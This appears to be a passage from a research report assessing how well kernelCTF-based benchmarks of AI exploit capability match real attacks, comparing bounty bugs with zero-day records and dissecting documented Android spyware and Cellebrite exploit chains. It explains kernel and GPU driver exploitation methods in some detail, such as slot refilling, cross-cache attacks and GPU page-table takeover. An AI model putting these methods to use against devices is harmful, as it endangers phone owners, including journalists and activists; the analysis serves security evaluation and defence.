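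In spring 2026 Google had already moved its Chrome and Android programs toward demanding proof. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google cut the basic reward for a Chrome memory bug to $500, paying more for bugs that attackers could reach and exploit. It also began to phase out two Chrome bonuses after a surge of AI-driven submissions. Google raised the top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million, for an attack that takes over the Pixel's security chip without any action by the user and survives a restart. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google's reasoning that AI had made it much easier to explain a bug, suggest a fix and find similar bugs. Google therefore had less need to pay people for that work.

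The Android program also changed how it treats Linux kernel bugs. It now concentrates on the components that Google maintains. Bugs in the general Linux kernel can still earn an Android reward, but only with "concrete proof of exploitability on Android or our devices."

Google's stated reasons for this change were the volume of AI-assisted reports and the kinds of bugs that AI finds less easily. It didn't publish any measurement of how many Linux bugs were exploitable on Android, so the change doesn't show that most Linux exploits fail on phones. Shehada and Qian's study gives a better idea of the numbers. They started with 10,301 Linux kernel bugs published between January 2024 and September 2026, and only 12% passed a first check for code that Android apps might be able to reach. After further checks, they tried to trigger 152 of the bugs from an ordinary app and succeeded with 38, so it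 is reasonable for the people who read the reports to ask for proof.

The share of kernelCTF bugs that work on phones could be well above 12%, particularly among recent submissions. The 12% is not an estimate for kernelCTF, because every bug in its corpus is already known to be exploitable on at least one machine. Bugs that earned the bonus for avoiding user namespaces also avoid one of the obstacles an Android app would face. The share will be lower for any part of the corpus that relies on io_uring.

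## Records of exploited zero-days as the comparison group

To see whether kernelCTF's bugs resemble the ones attackers use, we need a set of real attacks to compare them with. Three public records come closest. Google keeps two: Project Zero's list of zero-days, and a yearly review by Google Threat Intelligence Group, the team behind Charrier and colleagues' report. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the third, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog.

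The records differ in how closely they match bounty research. Most of the Android kernel bugs that Project Zero has analyzed were in vendor drivers, which kernelCTF machines don't have. Most of the recent Linux kernel bugs in KEV, however, were in upstream core code, where bounty researchers also work.

### How a bug gets into each record

Google Project Zero's *0day "In the Wild"* lists exploited zero-days from public reports, going back to July 2014. It generally covers only products that the team has studied or expects to study soon. It excludes software that no longer gets security updates, and bugs that attackers began exploiting only after they were published. It includes leaked exploits that attackers had very probably used, such as those from the spyware company Hacking Team. The team links to other people's analyses but doesn't vouch for them.

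Some of these bugs also have a root-cause analysis, which explains the flaw and how attackers exploited it. Stone (2020) dates the start of serious work on these analyses to late 2019. Analysts state whether they had access to the attackers' exploit, as CVE North Stars' *Google Project Zero Root Cause Analysis Template* shows. An analyst who has only the fix can usually locate the bug but has to guess at much of the rest.

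Charrier and colleagues combine Google's own investigations of zero-days with outside reports, some of which they could not confirm. Their newest review stops at the end of 2025. Every bug in it has a patch, so it leaves out any that attackers were still using in secret. The review gives totals by type of product, such as 39 bugs in operating systems, but no total for the Linux kernel.

CISA started KEV in 2021. US federal civilian agencies have to fix each bug on it, typically within two to three weeks after it is listed, according to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025). To qualify, a bug needs a CVE number (a public identifier that begins with a year), reliable evidence of exploitation, and clear instructions for fixing it. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) notes that a failed attempt can count as evidence, even one against a honeypot, a decoy system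 meant to attract attackers. CISA doesn't require the bug to have been a zero-day, so KEV can also include the n-days that Google's records exclude.

Outsiders often can't check CISA's evidence that a bug has been exploited. SecurityWeek reported that the agency had added several old Linux bugs to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, including kernel bugs with CVE numbers from 2010 and 2014, although nobody had publicly reported attacks using them. CISA may well have had private evidence. A government, a security company and a research team can each see different attacks, so *GCVE* (2026), a proposal for decentralized vulnerability records, treats disagreement between their lists as normal.

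KEV also omits many bugs for which there is evidence of exploitation. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) counted 1,766 KEV entries on November 3, 2026, but found evidence of exploitation for 3,758 bugs across a wider range of sources. Some of the additional evidence is weaker, such as Telegram posts classified by a language model.

### Where the exploited kernel bugs were

Stone's list of root-cause analyses covers about 70 bugs with CVE numbers from 2019 to 2024, in products from Windows to Safari. Eleven were in Android kernels, and none was specific to Linux servers. Two of the eleven were in upstream core code, one in sockets and one in epoll. Another was in Binder, an upstream driver that Android apps use to communicate with each other and with the system. The other eight were in vendor code, with three in Qualcomm's graphics driver, two in Arm's, and three in Samsung's additions,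 which included drivers for an AI chip and for resizing images.

KEV entries are harder to count. Premiere PC's *Kernel vulnerabilities* lists 13 for the Linux kernel up to October 2026, including two for bugs with CVE numbers from before 2019. The other 11 bugs were all in upstream core code. Six were in networking, two in the interface that lets programs use the kernel's encryption functions, and one each in timers, process groups and event notifications.

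That list omits at least four more recent bugs, all in upstream drivers. The Western Australian Government's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability* (2025) reported one in the driver for USB cameras, and CyberMaterial (2025) reported two in the driver for USB sound devices. The GCVE database has CISA's entry for another Binder bug. CISA files each bug under a vendor and product, so this count also excludes flaws in Qualcomm's or Arm's drivers, which appear under those companies' names.

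| Where the bug was | Project Zero's analyses (Android) | KEV (partial, Linux and Android kernel entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream core code | 2 | 11 |
| Upstream drivers | 1 | 4 |
| Vendor graphics drivers | 5 | not counted |
| Other vendor code | 3 | not counted |
| Total | 11 | 15 |

KernelCTF covers upstream core code, apart from the features that Google has disabled. It doesn't cover Binder, which exists for Android, and its virtual machines don't use cameras or sound devices. So the bounty covers at most 2 of the 11 bugs in Project Zero's analyses, or 18%. With so few cases the 95% interval is very wide, from 2% to 52%. (This is the exact binomial interval, which assumes that the 11 bugs are a random sample of the kernel bugs attackers use on Android phones.)

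Small changes to the count affect the share much less. Adding CVE-2025-38352, the kernel timer bug in the chain that Charrier and colleagues saw, would make the share 3 of 12, or 25%.

For the KEV entries, the share is at most 11 of 15 (73%), with an interval of 45% to 92% that accounts only for chance. Entries missing from the count could move the share further, and adding the vendor drivers that CISA lists elsewhere would lower it.

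We can now put real shares into the weighted-success formula, where c was the share of attackers' bugs that the tasks cover. Suppose an AI solves 60% of the tasks in upstream core code, an invented figure. Its success rate S on the attackers' mix of bugs would then fall within these limits:

| Source of the share | c | Lowest S | Highest S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero's analyses | 18% | 11% | 93% |
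| Same, low end of the interval | 2% | 1% | 99% |
| Same, high end of the interval | 52% | 31% | 79% |
| Partial KEV count | 73% | 44% | 71% |

For attacks on Android phones, we can infer almost nothing about S from the score unless we also assume something about how well the AI handles drivers. Even at the high end of the interval, the possible values span 48 percentage points. For the attacks in KEV, the range is 27 points, narrow enough to be of some use.

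A benchmark that included tasks on phone graphics drivers would cover 7 of Project Zero's 11 bugs, or 64%, and the range for S would shrink from 82 points to 36. Adding more tasks of the usual kinds wouldn't help much with phones. Besides kernelCTF exploits, Wang and colleagues took kernel tasks from syzbot's crash reports, but only for kernels running on x86 processors, the kind found in most PCs and servers.

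### Bugs that both researchers and attackers exploited

CVE-2024-1086, a use-after-free in nftables, is the clearest case of a bug that attackers used and that is also exploitable on a bounty machine. Its KEV entry records use in ransomware attacks. The notes to a public exploit, *CVE-2024-1086*, list KernelCTF among the systems on which the exploit works, but that doesn't prove that anyone won a bounty with it.

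CVE-2021-22555, a memory bug in netfilter, is a borderline case. LinuxSecurity reports that CISA added it to KEV in October 2025, but also dates its discovery to May 2025, which can't be right for a bug with a 2021 number. KernelCTF began in 2023 with kernels that already had the fix, so only the older kCTF program could have had targets with this bug. CVE-2025-38352, the timer bug, is in both KEV and Charrier and colleagues' review, but there is no clear sign that anyone won a kernelCTF bounty with it.

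This list is short, as we should expect even if researchers and attackers had identical preferences. Shehada and Qian collected 5,031 Linux kernel bugs with CVE numbers from 2026 alone, counting only up to September. Two groups choosing a few dozen bugs each from a pool of thousands would rarely choose the same one. Zero-days are even less likely to overlap, because Linux developers fix a bug soon after either group's use of it becomes known.

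The parts of the kernel where the two groups find bugs make a more informative comparison. One of Project Zero's two core bugs was in epoll, as was Bad Epoll, which won one of kernelCTF's larger rewards. Six of the eleven core bugs in the KEV count were in networking, which also features heavily in researchers' write-ups. Attackers and bounty researchers therefore seem to look in similar places in upstream code.

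### What the records miss

These records include only attacks that someone detected. Google Project Zero describes its list as a record of attackers' failures and warns against drawing broad conclusions about their behavior from it. It also advises against using the list to compare platforms, because the chance of detection probably differs between phones and desktop computers. The same problem applies to phones and servers. If the two columns of the count were combined, half of the 26 bugs would be in core code, but that figure wouldn't describe any real attacker.

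Differences in detection could also distort the count for phones alone. Suppose a core kernel exploit is only half as likely as a driver exploit to end up in Project Zero's analyses. Correcting for this would mean counting each of the two recorded core bugs twice, which would raise the core share from 2 of 11 (18%) to 4 of 13 (31%). Core bugs would make up half of the total if driver exploits were 4.5 times as likely to be recorded as core exploits.

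A gap that large is possible. An exploit for upstream code may work on phones from many manufacturers, so a surveillance vendor has more to lose if someone discovers it and may save it for a few important targets. But the exploit is also useful against more people, and each use is another chance for someone to discover it. We don't know which effect is stronger, so we can't tell whether the missing exploits would make the bounty look more or less representative.

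The records probably make core bugs look rarer in phone attacks than they are, and so make kernelCTF look less relevant. In an experiment, Shehada and Qian's agents exploited 17 bugs from an ordinary Android app, but only three of those bugs had appeared in Google's Android security bulletins by October 2026. If phone makers don't recognize an upstream bug as an Android problem, investigators have less reason to look for it on phones.

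The KEV entry for CVE-2026-53362, for example, describes an "unspecified vulnerability" in IPv6 networking and lists Red Hat and SUSE, two Linux distributions for servers and PCs. A reader couldn't tell from the entry what kind of bug it was, or that an exploit for it might work on a phone. Shehada and Qian's agent used the bug to take over a Pixel 10, and the Pixel models they examined still had no fix in mid-September 2026.

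KEV probably has the opposite bias, toward bugs with published exploits. When someone publishes an exploit, criminals can copy it and defenders learn what to look for, so attacks that use it should be more common and easier to catch. Bounty programs publish many exploits. Attackers copying researchers may therefore explain some of the resemblance between KEV and kernelCTF, and that part of the resemblance would be weak evidence about the bugs attackers find themselves. This doesn't distort the comparison for attackers who rely on published exploits, because those are the bugs they use.

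Investigators also often recover only part of an attack. Charrier and colleagues attribute some of the 2025 rise in mobile zero-days to researchers finding more complete exploit chains, where earlier they sometimes found only one bug. An investigator who captures only the malicious web page may never see the kernel stage. This surely lowers the count of recorded kernel bugs, but there's no obvious reason it would hide core bugs more often than driver bugs.

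The entries are also less independent than the interval calculations require. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) found that a quarter of that year's detected zero-days were closely related to bugs that were already public. Two of the eleven Android bugs have consecutive CVE numbers and were in the same Qualcomm driver, so they may be one discovery. The true range of uncertainty is therefore wider than 2% to 52%.

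Finally, the records count bugs, while the formula requires shares of the exploits that attackers use. A graphics driver bug that a surveillance vendor used on thousands of phones gets one entry, and so does a networking bug that someone tried once against a honeypot. Nobody has published usage figures that would let us correct for this.

These data are too sparse to weight a benchmark precisely, and a single "attacker-weighted" score based on them would be misleading, but they do show which tasks are missing. A benchmark without vendor drivers leaves out most of the kernel bugs that attackers use on Android phones, unless core exploits are several times less likely to be detected than driver exploits. Developers who want to weight their results should use separate weights for phones and servers, and report a range for phones until they have tested the AI on some driver bugs.

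## The kernel stage in documented attacks on Android phones

A list of exploited bugs gives little idea of what attackers gained from each one, but Google and the human rights organization Amnesty International have published several detailed analyses of individual attacks on Android phones. The attackers used kernel exploits mainly to take over a phone after its owner opened a malicious link, or to get into a phone that police had seized. Many of the bugs were in upstream code, but only three of the bugs in the best-known attacks were in code that kernelCTF machines also run.

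### The Binder bug and NSO Group

In late summer 2019, Google received information suggesting that NSO Group, which sells the Pegasus spyware, had a zero-day exploit for Android. Google had no copy of the exploit but had details of what NSO was offering, including marketing material. The exploit used a use-after-free bug in the kernel, worked from inside Chrome's sandbox, and needed little or no adjustment for each device. It worked on the Pixel 1 and 2 but not on the Pixel 3.

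Stone compared the Pixel 2 and Pixel 3 kernels and found one bug that matched every detail, CVE-2019-2215. It was in Binder, the upstream driver that Android apps use to communicate. A program could use epoll to watch its Binder connection and then signal to Binder that it had finished. The kernel then freed a record for the connection while epoll still had the address of a list inside that record.

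Stone and Jann Horn, a colleague at Project Zero, wrote their own exploit, which triggered the bug twice. The first time, it leaked the address of the kernel's record of the attacking program. The second time, it overwrote a field in that record that limited which memory the program could access, which let the program read and write kernel memory. The details Google had received suggested that NSO's exploit changed the same field.

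The bug was technically an n-day. Google's syzbot had publicly reported it in November 2017, and developers fixed it in several kernels the following February. But the fix never appeared in an Android security bulletin, and many phones, including the Pixel 2, still had the bug in autumn 2019. So at least one bug that a surveillance vendor apparently chose came from syzbot, which ExploitGym also uses as a source.

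The details match the bug convincingly. The evidence that NSO's clients used the exploit on real people is weaker, because Stone inferred it from the marketing material and other context. Other attackers certainly used the bug. Trend Micro's *First Binder Exploit Linked to SideWinder APT Group* (2020) describes three malicious apps on Google Play, one of which exploited Binder, that worked together to collect users' data. That attack started from an app on the phone and needed no browser exploit.

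### Sockets and epoll

Another surveillance vendor, Wintego, exploited CVE-2021-0920, a bug in the upstream kernel's socket code. *A deep dive into an in-the-wild Android exploit* (Jin, 2022) dates the earliest captured sample to November 2020, a year before Android received a fix. The attackers first used exploits for Chrome or Samsung's browser to run code inside the browser's sandbox. They then used the kernel exploit to escape the sandbox and gain root on phones such as the Galaxy S10 and S20.

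Linux programs can send each other open files through sockets, and a socket is itself a kind of file. A program can therefore leave socket A in a message waiting at socket B, leave B in a message waiting at A, and close both. Programs can no longer collect those messages, so the kernel has a cleanup routine that finds and frees them. The bug let a program look at a waiting message, without removing it, while the cleanup was still running. With the right timing, the cleanup freed a message that was still in use.

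The moment was so brief that the exploit ran many threads at once and created as much garbage as possible to slow the cleanup. *Monitoring Surveillance Vendors* (Jin, Resell and colleagues, 2022) calls it the most complicated Android kernel exploit found in the wild in 2021. It had two main versions. The version for older phones defeated KASLR by reading a page of kernel memory and comparing its fingerprint with a table of 512 possibilities. The version for newer phones corrupted pipes, the kernel objects that carry data between programs, and used them to read and write kernel memory.

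A Red Hat developer had found the bug in 2016 and described it in a public email thread, but Linux developers didn't fix it until someone reported it again in 2021. The zero-day had been public for about four years by the time of the first known attack.

Once the attackers controlled the kernel and had bypassed a protective layer that Samsung runs beneath it, they could turn off SELinux's restrictions and run their program as root. They then copied the message databases of WhatsApp, Line and Telegram, which Android normally blocks other apps from reading. They also disabled security settings and removed antivirus programs.

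Jin and colleagues list the Binder bug as another way out of the sandbox in the same chain. They also found the same misspelled file name in the chain's spyware and in that of a Google Play app that exploited Binder. The attackers may have shared code or a supplier, so these attacks may not be independent examples of what attackers choose.

A third vendor, Cytrox, used CVE-2021-1048, a bug in epoll itself. *Protecting Android users from 0-Day attacks* (Lecigne and Resell, 2022) describes three campaigns in 2021 in which Cytrox's government-backed clients emailed one-time links to Android users, with only tens of targets in each campaign. In the third, that October, the attackers broke into an up-to-date Samsung phone running the latest version of Chrome. They used a zero-day to run code in Chrome's page-rendering process, then used the epoll bug to attack the kernel directly from the sandbox.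 Linux developers had fixed the bug more than a year earlier without marking it as a security problem. Samsung's kernels still lacked the fix, while Pixel phones had it.

This exploit took a shorter route than most. In Jin and colleagues' outline, the exploit makes the kernel treat one file as another, which lets the attackers change the in-memory copy of a standard library that privileged processes also use. Those processes then run the attackers' code. The outline has no step for defeating KASLR. A small program called Alien, running inside several of these processes, loaded the Predator spyware and carried out its commands, such as recording audio or hiding apps. Cytrox belonged to Intellexa, the group of companies that sells Predator, so the October chain is one of the clearer public examples of an Intellexa kernel exploit.

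### Six bugs against Samsung's browser

In December 2022, attackers sent text messages with one-time links to phones in the United Arab Emirates. The links led to a page identical to one in software by the vendor Variston. Lecigne (2023), in *Spyware vendors use 0-days and n-days against popular platforms*, therefore suggests that the attacker may have been a customer or partner of Variston. The page attacked the latest version of Samsung's browser in four steps:

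1. CVE-2022-4262, a Chrome zero-day that also affected Samsung's browser, let the attackers run code there.
2. CVE-2022-3038, which Chrome's developers had fixed in August, let them out of the browser's sandbox.
3. CVE-2022-22706, in Arm's Mali graphics driver, gave them the powers of Android's system user. Arm had published a fix in January, but Samsung's latest phone software didn't include it.
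4. CVE-2023-0266, in upstream sound code, let them read and write kernel memory.

The attackers also used two bugs that leaked kernel information, CVE-2023-26083 in Arm's driver and CVE-2023-21492 in Samsung's code. Finally, they installed spyware that could decrypt data from chat and browser apps.

The sound bug's status as a zero-day is debatable. Jenkins (2023) traces it to 2017, when Linux developers moved a lock that prevented conflicting operations on sound controls and left the code for 32-bit programs without one. In March 2021, another change incidentally restored the lock for write operations. Nobody recognized this as a security fix, so Android's kernels didn't receive it, and attackers exploited the bug 21 months later. Google counts the bug as a zero-day, but someone comparing the newer Linux code with Android's could have noticed the difference.

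The missing lock led to a use-after-free. The attackers refilled the freed memory using features of the Arm graphics driver, although the bug was unrelated to graphics. The driver's performance-tracing feature also sent kernel addresses to ordinary programs, which defeated KASLR and let the attackers place 16 bytes of their own data at a known address.

Together, these let them write to any kernel address, but only when they won a race. They therefore first overwrote the kernel's version name, which any program can look up, so they could see when a write had worked. They then used the write to change how the kernel handled one of Android's shared-memory files, which let them read and write kernel memory reliably.

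A tally of bugs would count this as an exploit of upstream code, yet two of its steps, refilling the memory and leaking an address, depended on Arm's driver. An AI that exploited the same bug on a server would have to do both another way, so its success there would be weak evidence that it could find the methods that use Arm's driver. The weighted-success formula sorts exploits by their main bug, so it probably overstates how well a score on upstream bugs predicts success on phones.

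The attackers also started with more power than an ordinary app or a kernelCTF account has. Before they used the sound bug, they had exploited another kernel driver to run as Android's system user.

### Unlocking phones in Serbia

Cellebrite sells tools that police use to unlock phones and extract data from them. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison*, published in December 2024, documented how Serbian authorities misused these tools, alongside spyware, against journalists and activists. In one case, from December 2023, an exploit crashed the kernel of an activist's phone. Amnesty International had no copy of the exploit, but it shared logs of the crashes with Google.

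The logs pointed to a Qualcomm driver that passes multimedia work to a separate processor. Jenkins (2024) couldn't identify the bug from the logs alone, so Jenkins and Horn searched the whole driver. In two and a half months they found six bugs, three of which could have caused the crashes. Jenkins ruled out one because it would probably have left other messages in the logs, and another because it affected only newer kernels. That left CVE-2024-43047, a use-after-free bug. Google was confident enough to list it as exploited, though Jenkins acknowledges that the match isn't proven.

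The logs also showed that the kernel had read the number 1702834303 where the driver expected a small channel number. As a Unix timestamp, that number is a time on December 17, 2023, and Jenkins concluded that it was probably when a file had last changed. So the attackers had apparently refilled the freed memory with the kernel's notifications about changed files, then probably refilled it again with pipes.

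The program that crashed was named falcon, as was a Cellebrite tool that Amnesty International later found on another phone. Someone had copied it onto that phone through Android's debugging connection. If the 2023 program arrived the same way, the exploit started as an ordinary program on an unlocked phone. Exploits in kernelCTF start from a similar position, but kernelCTF machines don't have the Qualcomm driver.

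Qualcomm fixed the bug in October 2024, ten months after the attack. Attackers had exploited this driver before. Zero Day Engineering, a security research firm, describes CVE-2023-33063, an earlier bug in the driver that Google's trackers marked as exploited in October 2023.

### Attacking the kernel through a USB port

In the next Serbian case, plainclothes officers took a 23-year-old student to a police station in Belgrade on December 25, 2024. The student, called Vedran in Amnesty International's *Cellebrite zero-day exploit used to target phone of Serbian student activist* (2025), switched off his Samsung Galaxy A32 and handed it over. Someone turned the locked phone back on and connected a USB device at 20:24. Four minutes later, code was running on the phone as root, and by 20:37 the screen was unlocked.

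A kernelCTF exploit starts as a program on the target machine, where it can make system calls, check the kernel's version, and fill memory with ordinary requests. The attackers could not run a program on Vedran's phone before the attack. They could only plug something into the USB port and control what it sent, and no kernelCTF instance offers that starting position.

When someone plugs in a USB device, the device identifies itself and the kernel chooses a driver for it. Cellebrite's adapter seems to have posed as a webcam, two sound cards, a touchpad and a mouse. Linux has special code for each of these models, some of it more than a decade old. The webcam code, which applies to only one model, allowed a write past the end of a buffer (CVE-2024-53104). A fake sound card sent its description twice, and the second listed more configurations than the kernel had allocated memory for (CVE-2024-53197).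 The touchpad code could leak leftover kernel memory (CVE-2024-50302).

The attackers couldn't use system calls to arrange the kernel's memory, so they may have arranged it by repeatedly connecting and disconnecting the fake devices. The mouse connected at least 42 times, and code ran as root about ten seconds after one of those connections. Amnesty International couldn't tell which of the devices were necessary. The adapter seems to have run several related exploits in turn, perhaps because it first had to identify the phone's kernel.

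All three bugs were in upstream drivers, and Amnesty International estimates that the exploit chain could affect more than a billion Android devices. Its researchers first saw traces of the exploit in mid-2024. Linux developers fixed the webcam and sound bugs in November 2024, but the first of those fixes didn't reach Android's security bulletin until February 2025.

A benchmark could probably include this kind of attack without using real phones. The bugs are in upstream code, and the USB devices Cellebrite used were themselves emulated in software, so a virtual machine with a simulated USB port might be enough. An AI's kernelCTF results are a weaker guide to how well it would do at this kind of attack than at most other attacks on upstream code, because much of what it practices on bounty tasks involves system calls.

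After unlocking the phone, the officers tried to install an app through Chrome. Android asked for a fingerprint or PIN, which appears to have stopped them. Attackers who understood the exploit could probably have used root access to install the app without that prompt. The officers evidently had a finished tool but knew little about how it worked.

### Recent cases and missing kernel stages

Less is public about the newest attacks. CVE-2025-38352, the timer bug in the chain that Charrier and colleagues reported, is evidence that attackers were still finding useful bugs in the core kernel in 2025.

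Google's March 2026 Android bulletin included CVE-2026-21385, which Aviatrix places in Qualcomm's graphics component. According to Codekeeper, the bulletin described "limited, targeted" exploitation, and an attacker needed local access to the phone. The bug was therefore probably a later step in an exploit chain. Security experts suspected a state or a spyware vendor, mainly because of the bulletin's wording and similar past cases.

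Investigators often fail to recover the kernel stage. In Cytrox's first campaign, Google saw a link that made Chrome open a page in Samsung's browser, but captured nothing that followed. In the second, Google recovered an exploit that used two Chrome bugs to escape the browser's sandbox. That exploit then downloaded a second exploit, which Google never obtained, to gain higher privileges. Investigators have fewer chances to catch the privilege escalation when attackers deliver it separately, and only after the earlier steps have worked.

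In other cases, investigators know which bug the attackers used but are missing another part of the attack. Lecigne describes a chain from November 2022 that targeted people in Italy, Malaysia and Kazakhstan and ended with CVE-2022-38181, a bug in Arm's graphics driver. Arm had fixed the bug in August, but phone makers had been slow to adopt the fix. Google couldn't obtain the spyware the chain was meant to install.

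Stone examined a partial exploit chain from late 2020 that Google believed belonged to a surveillance vendor. All three bugs were in Samsung's own code. One let the attackers read and write files through the clipboard, and another leaked kernel information. An AI trained only on upstream bugs would have had little direct preparation for this chain.

Some attackers, such as those who sent malicious image files to Samsung phones, didn't need to exploit the kernel. Most of the attacks with a well-documented kernel stage required the victim to open a link or the attacker to have physical access to the phone. Project Zero built its demonstration against the Pixel 9 partly because people had questioned whether anyone but the best-resourced attackers could take over a modern Android phone without the victim clicking anything.

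### How the cases compare with bounty exploits

The table lists the main kernel bugs in the best-known attacks. The last column shows whether kernelCTF machines run the same code, although their settings could still make a particular bug impossible to exploit.

| Bug | Where the code lives | Where the kernel stage started | Code on kernelCTF machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-2215 | Binder (upstream) | Browser sandbox or ordinary app | No |
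| CVE-2021-0920 | Sockets (upstream) | Browser sandbox | Yes |
| CVE-2021-1048 | epoll (upstream) | Browser sandbox | Yes |
| CVE-2023-0266 | Sound (upstream) | Android system process | No |
| CVE-2024-43047 | Qualcomm driver | Probably a program on an unlocked phone | No |
| CVE-2024-53104, -53197 and -50302 | USB drivers (upstream) | USB port of a locked phone | No |
| CVE-2025-38352 | Timers (upstream) | After exploits for Chrome and a graphics library | Yes |

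The attackers' exploits resemble bounty exploits most closely in their methods. The Binder, socket, sound and Qualcomm bugs were all use-after-frees. The attackers refilled freed memory, leaked addresses and turned a weak primitive into a stronger one, as kernelCTF researchers do. Like many researchers, they also chose some bugs from public information. The Binder and epoll bugs already had upstream fixes, and the socket bug had been public since 2016. Benchmarks based on kernelCTF give an AI the same task of turning a known upstream bug into an exploit.

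The starting positions differ much more. None of these attackers started from an account on a server, and only the Qualcomm exploit seems to have started from anything similar. Wintego and Cytrox needed bugs that code inside a browser's sandbox could reach, so that they didn't have to find a separate way out of it. A kernelCTF researcher can win a flag with a bug that sandboxed code can't reach. The two vendors used sockets and epoll, the kind of basic features that bounty researchers also attack, so some bounty bugs should be useful from a sandbox too.

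The cases also provide some evidence that skill transfers between kinds of kernel code, at least for people. Horn helped write the Binder exploit, analyzed the epoll bug for Google, and then found the first of the six bugs in Qualcomm's driver "quite quickly". Horn is an exceptional researcher, and finding a driver bug is only part of exploiting it. Still, if an AI's skills transfer as well as Horn's did, its results on upstream bugs would be better evidence of its ability to attack phones than we would expect from the differences in code.

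## GPU and vendor driver bugs compared with core kernel bugs

KernelCTF leaves out the vendor drivers that attackers often exploit on Android phones. That gap matters less for the many driver bugs that take the same skills to exploit as a bounty task. Exploits for about half of the well-documented driver bugs start the way a typical bounty exploit does, and the later steps often use the same techniques. Some of the other bugs are much easier to exploit than a bounty bug, and a few depend on how a particular chip behaves.

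### Why attackers choose drivers

Almost every app uses the graphics processor (GPU) to draw on the screen, so Android lets ordinary apps open the GPU's driver directly. Most Android phones have either a Qualcomm Adreno or an Arm Mali GPU. An attacker can therefore cover many phones with few bugs, as the security researcher Man Yue Mo points out in GitHub's *Pwning the all Google phone with a non-Google bug* (2023).

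Jenkins checked which drivers an ordinary app could reach on three phones, and the GPU driver was the most consistently available. On the Pixel 7, an app could reach little else. The other two phones, which had MediaTek chips, also exposed drivers for decoding pictures and tuning performance. Attackers who have already taken over a more privileged process may be able to reach more drivers. For example, the process that decodes media can reach BigWave, the video driver that Project Zero attacked on the Pixel 9.

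Mistakes in GPU drivers can also be more serious. An app and the GPU share data, so the driver decides which physical memory each can access and when to take it back. Mo traces many of the Mali bugs to this code. A mistake there can give an app direct access to memory that now belongs to something else, whereas a mistake in networking code often damages just one small record.

Vendor drivers seem to get less scrutiny than upstream code. Project Zero calls them a "soft target" and notes that Google had detected attackers using 16 Android driver bugs since 2023. InfoconDB's *The Way To Android Root*, a summary of a conference talk, reports at least nine exploitable bugs in the Adreno driver. Jenkins found a bug in a MediaTek driver that MediaTek's own code-checking tool had already caught. The company had fixed it in some versions of the driver in 2021, but a fully updated Xiaomi phone still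 had it about two years later. Upstream Linux also has old bugs, such as GhostLock, so the two differ only in degree.

On Samsung phones, attackers have another reason to attack the GPU. The protective layer that Samsung runs beneath the kernel monitors only the main processor, and the GPU writes to memory by a separate route. In *From graphics driver to root shell*, Pazukhin (2026) says this is why many attack tools seen in the wild use GPU exploits made for particular devices. Pazukhin works for Jamf, which sells phone security software and sees some of these tools.

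### Refilling a slot in the kernel's allocator

The kernel manages memory in blocks called pages, usually 4 KB each. Its allocator divides some pages into equal slots for small objects. In a typical kernelCTF exploit for a use-after-free, the attacker has to refill one particular slot with a chosen object, as in the invented example with the watch record, often more than once.

Refilling the slot takes the most knowledge of the allocator. The new object has to be the right size and hold useful values in the right positions, and it usually has to be allocated on the same processor core that freed the old one. Jang and colleagues say their benchmark requires this kind of reasoning about memory layout.

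Some objects, such as the kernel's records of open files, have slots that no other kind of object can use. ptr-yudai (2023) explains the usual way around this, a cross-cache attack. The attacker fills whole pages with the restricted object and then frees every object on them, so the kernel takes back the empty pages and can use them for something else. Bounty researchers therefore also have to think about whole pages, even when the bug involves a single small object.

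### Mali bugs and pages that stay accessible

Some GPU bugs immediately give the attacker access to a whole page of memory. The clearest example is in GitHub's *Bypassing MTE with CVE-2025-0072*, where Mo exploits a bug in the driver for newer Mali GPUs.

An app sends work to these GPUs through a queue, and the driver gives the queue some pages that the app can also access. The driver keeps only one record of the queue's pages. Mo found a way to detach the queue and attach it again, so that it received new pages while the app still had the old ones. The new pages replaced the old ones in this record. When the app then gave up the old pages, the driver used the record to choose which pages to free, and freed the new ones, which the app could still read and write.

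Mo could now access whatever the driver stored in those pages next. Mo arranged for it to be a page table, which translates the addresses a program or GPU uses into physical memory locations. By editing the GPU's page table, Mo could make the GPU read or write any physical memory, including kernel code. According to GitHub Security Lab, in an older Mali bug, CVE-2022-20186, the leftover page could go to another app, giving the attacker access to that app's data.

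This route also avoids most of the trouble KASLR causes, because most phones load the kernel's code at a fixed physical address. According to the security researcher xploitbengineer, Samsung is the only major phone maker that also randomizes the physical address.

The Mali bugs that attackers are known to have used were less simple. CVE-2022-38181, part of the exploit chain used against people in Italy, Malaysia and Kazakhstan, starts as an ordinary slot-refilling problem. When a phone runs short of memory, the driver can free its record of a memory region but keep a pointer to that record. According to GitHub, Mo used up memory a little at a time, checking after each step whether the record had been freed, and then refilled the slot with a record for another region.

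The replacement was a real record of the same type, so Mo didn't have to forge one. Unlike the original, it described a memory region whose pages the driver allowed a second region to share. When Mo used the stale pointer to free the pages, the second region kept its access to them. Mo then took over a GPU page table, as in the newer exploit. Someone who had practiced only on kernelCTF bugs would recognize the first half of this exploit but would have to learn the driver's rules for sharing memory to complete the second half.

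CVE-2023-4211, another exploited Mali bug, resembles a bounty bug even more closely. Stone and Horn found that the driver keeps a pointer to the kernel's record of a process's memory. If two processes shut down parts of their connection to the driver at the wrong moment, the kernel frees that record and the driver then changes a counter inside it. The bug doesn't leave a page accessible. Stone and Horn had to add a five-second delay to the driver for their demonstration to work, so attackers presumably had to win a very tight race. Their analysis doesn't describe how the attackers then took over the kernel.

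### A mistake in the GPU's own software

GPUs also run their own software, called microcode, which processes commands from apps and the kernel. CVE-2025-21479 is a bug in the microcode of Adreno GPUs. NVD's *CVE-2025-21479* (2025), the bug's entry in the US vulnerability database, records that CISA added it to its list of exploited bugs in June 2025. Security Boulevard's *Qualcomm Fixes Three Adreno GPU Flaws Abused in Android Attacks* (2025) quotes Qualcomm's notice that this bug and two others in Adreno GPUs "may be under limited, targeted exploitation".

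Commands reach Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs in nested lists. The kernel's list is level 0, and apps' lists have higher numbers. The GPU accepts certain powerful commands only from level 0. Its microcode checked only the last two binary digits of the level number, which worked while the highest level was 3. Newer Adreno GPUs added level 4, which is 100 in binary. Because the last two digits are 00, the GPU treated an app's commands at level 4 as if they came from the kernel. Qualcomm fixed the bug by checking three digits.

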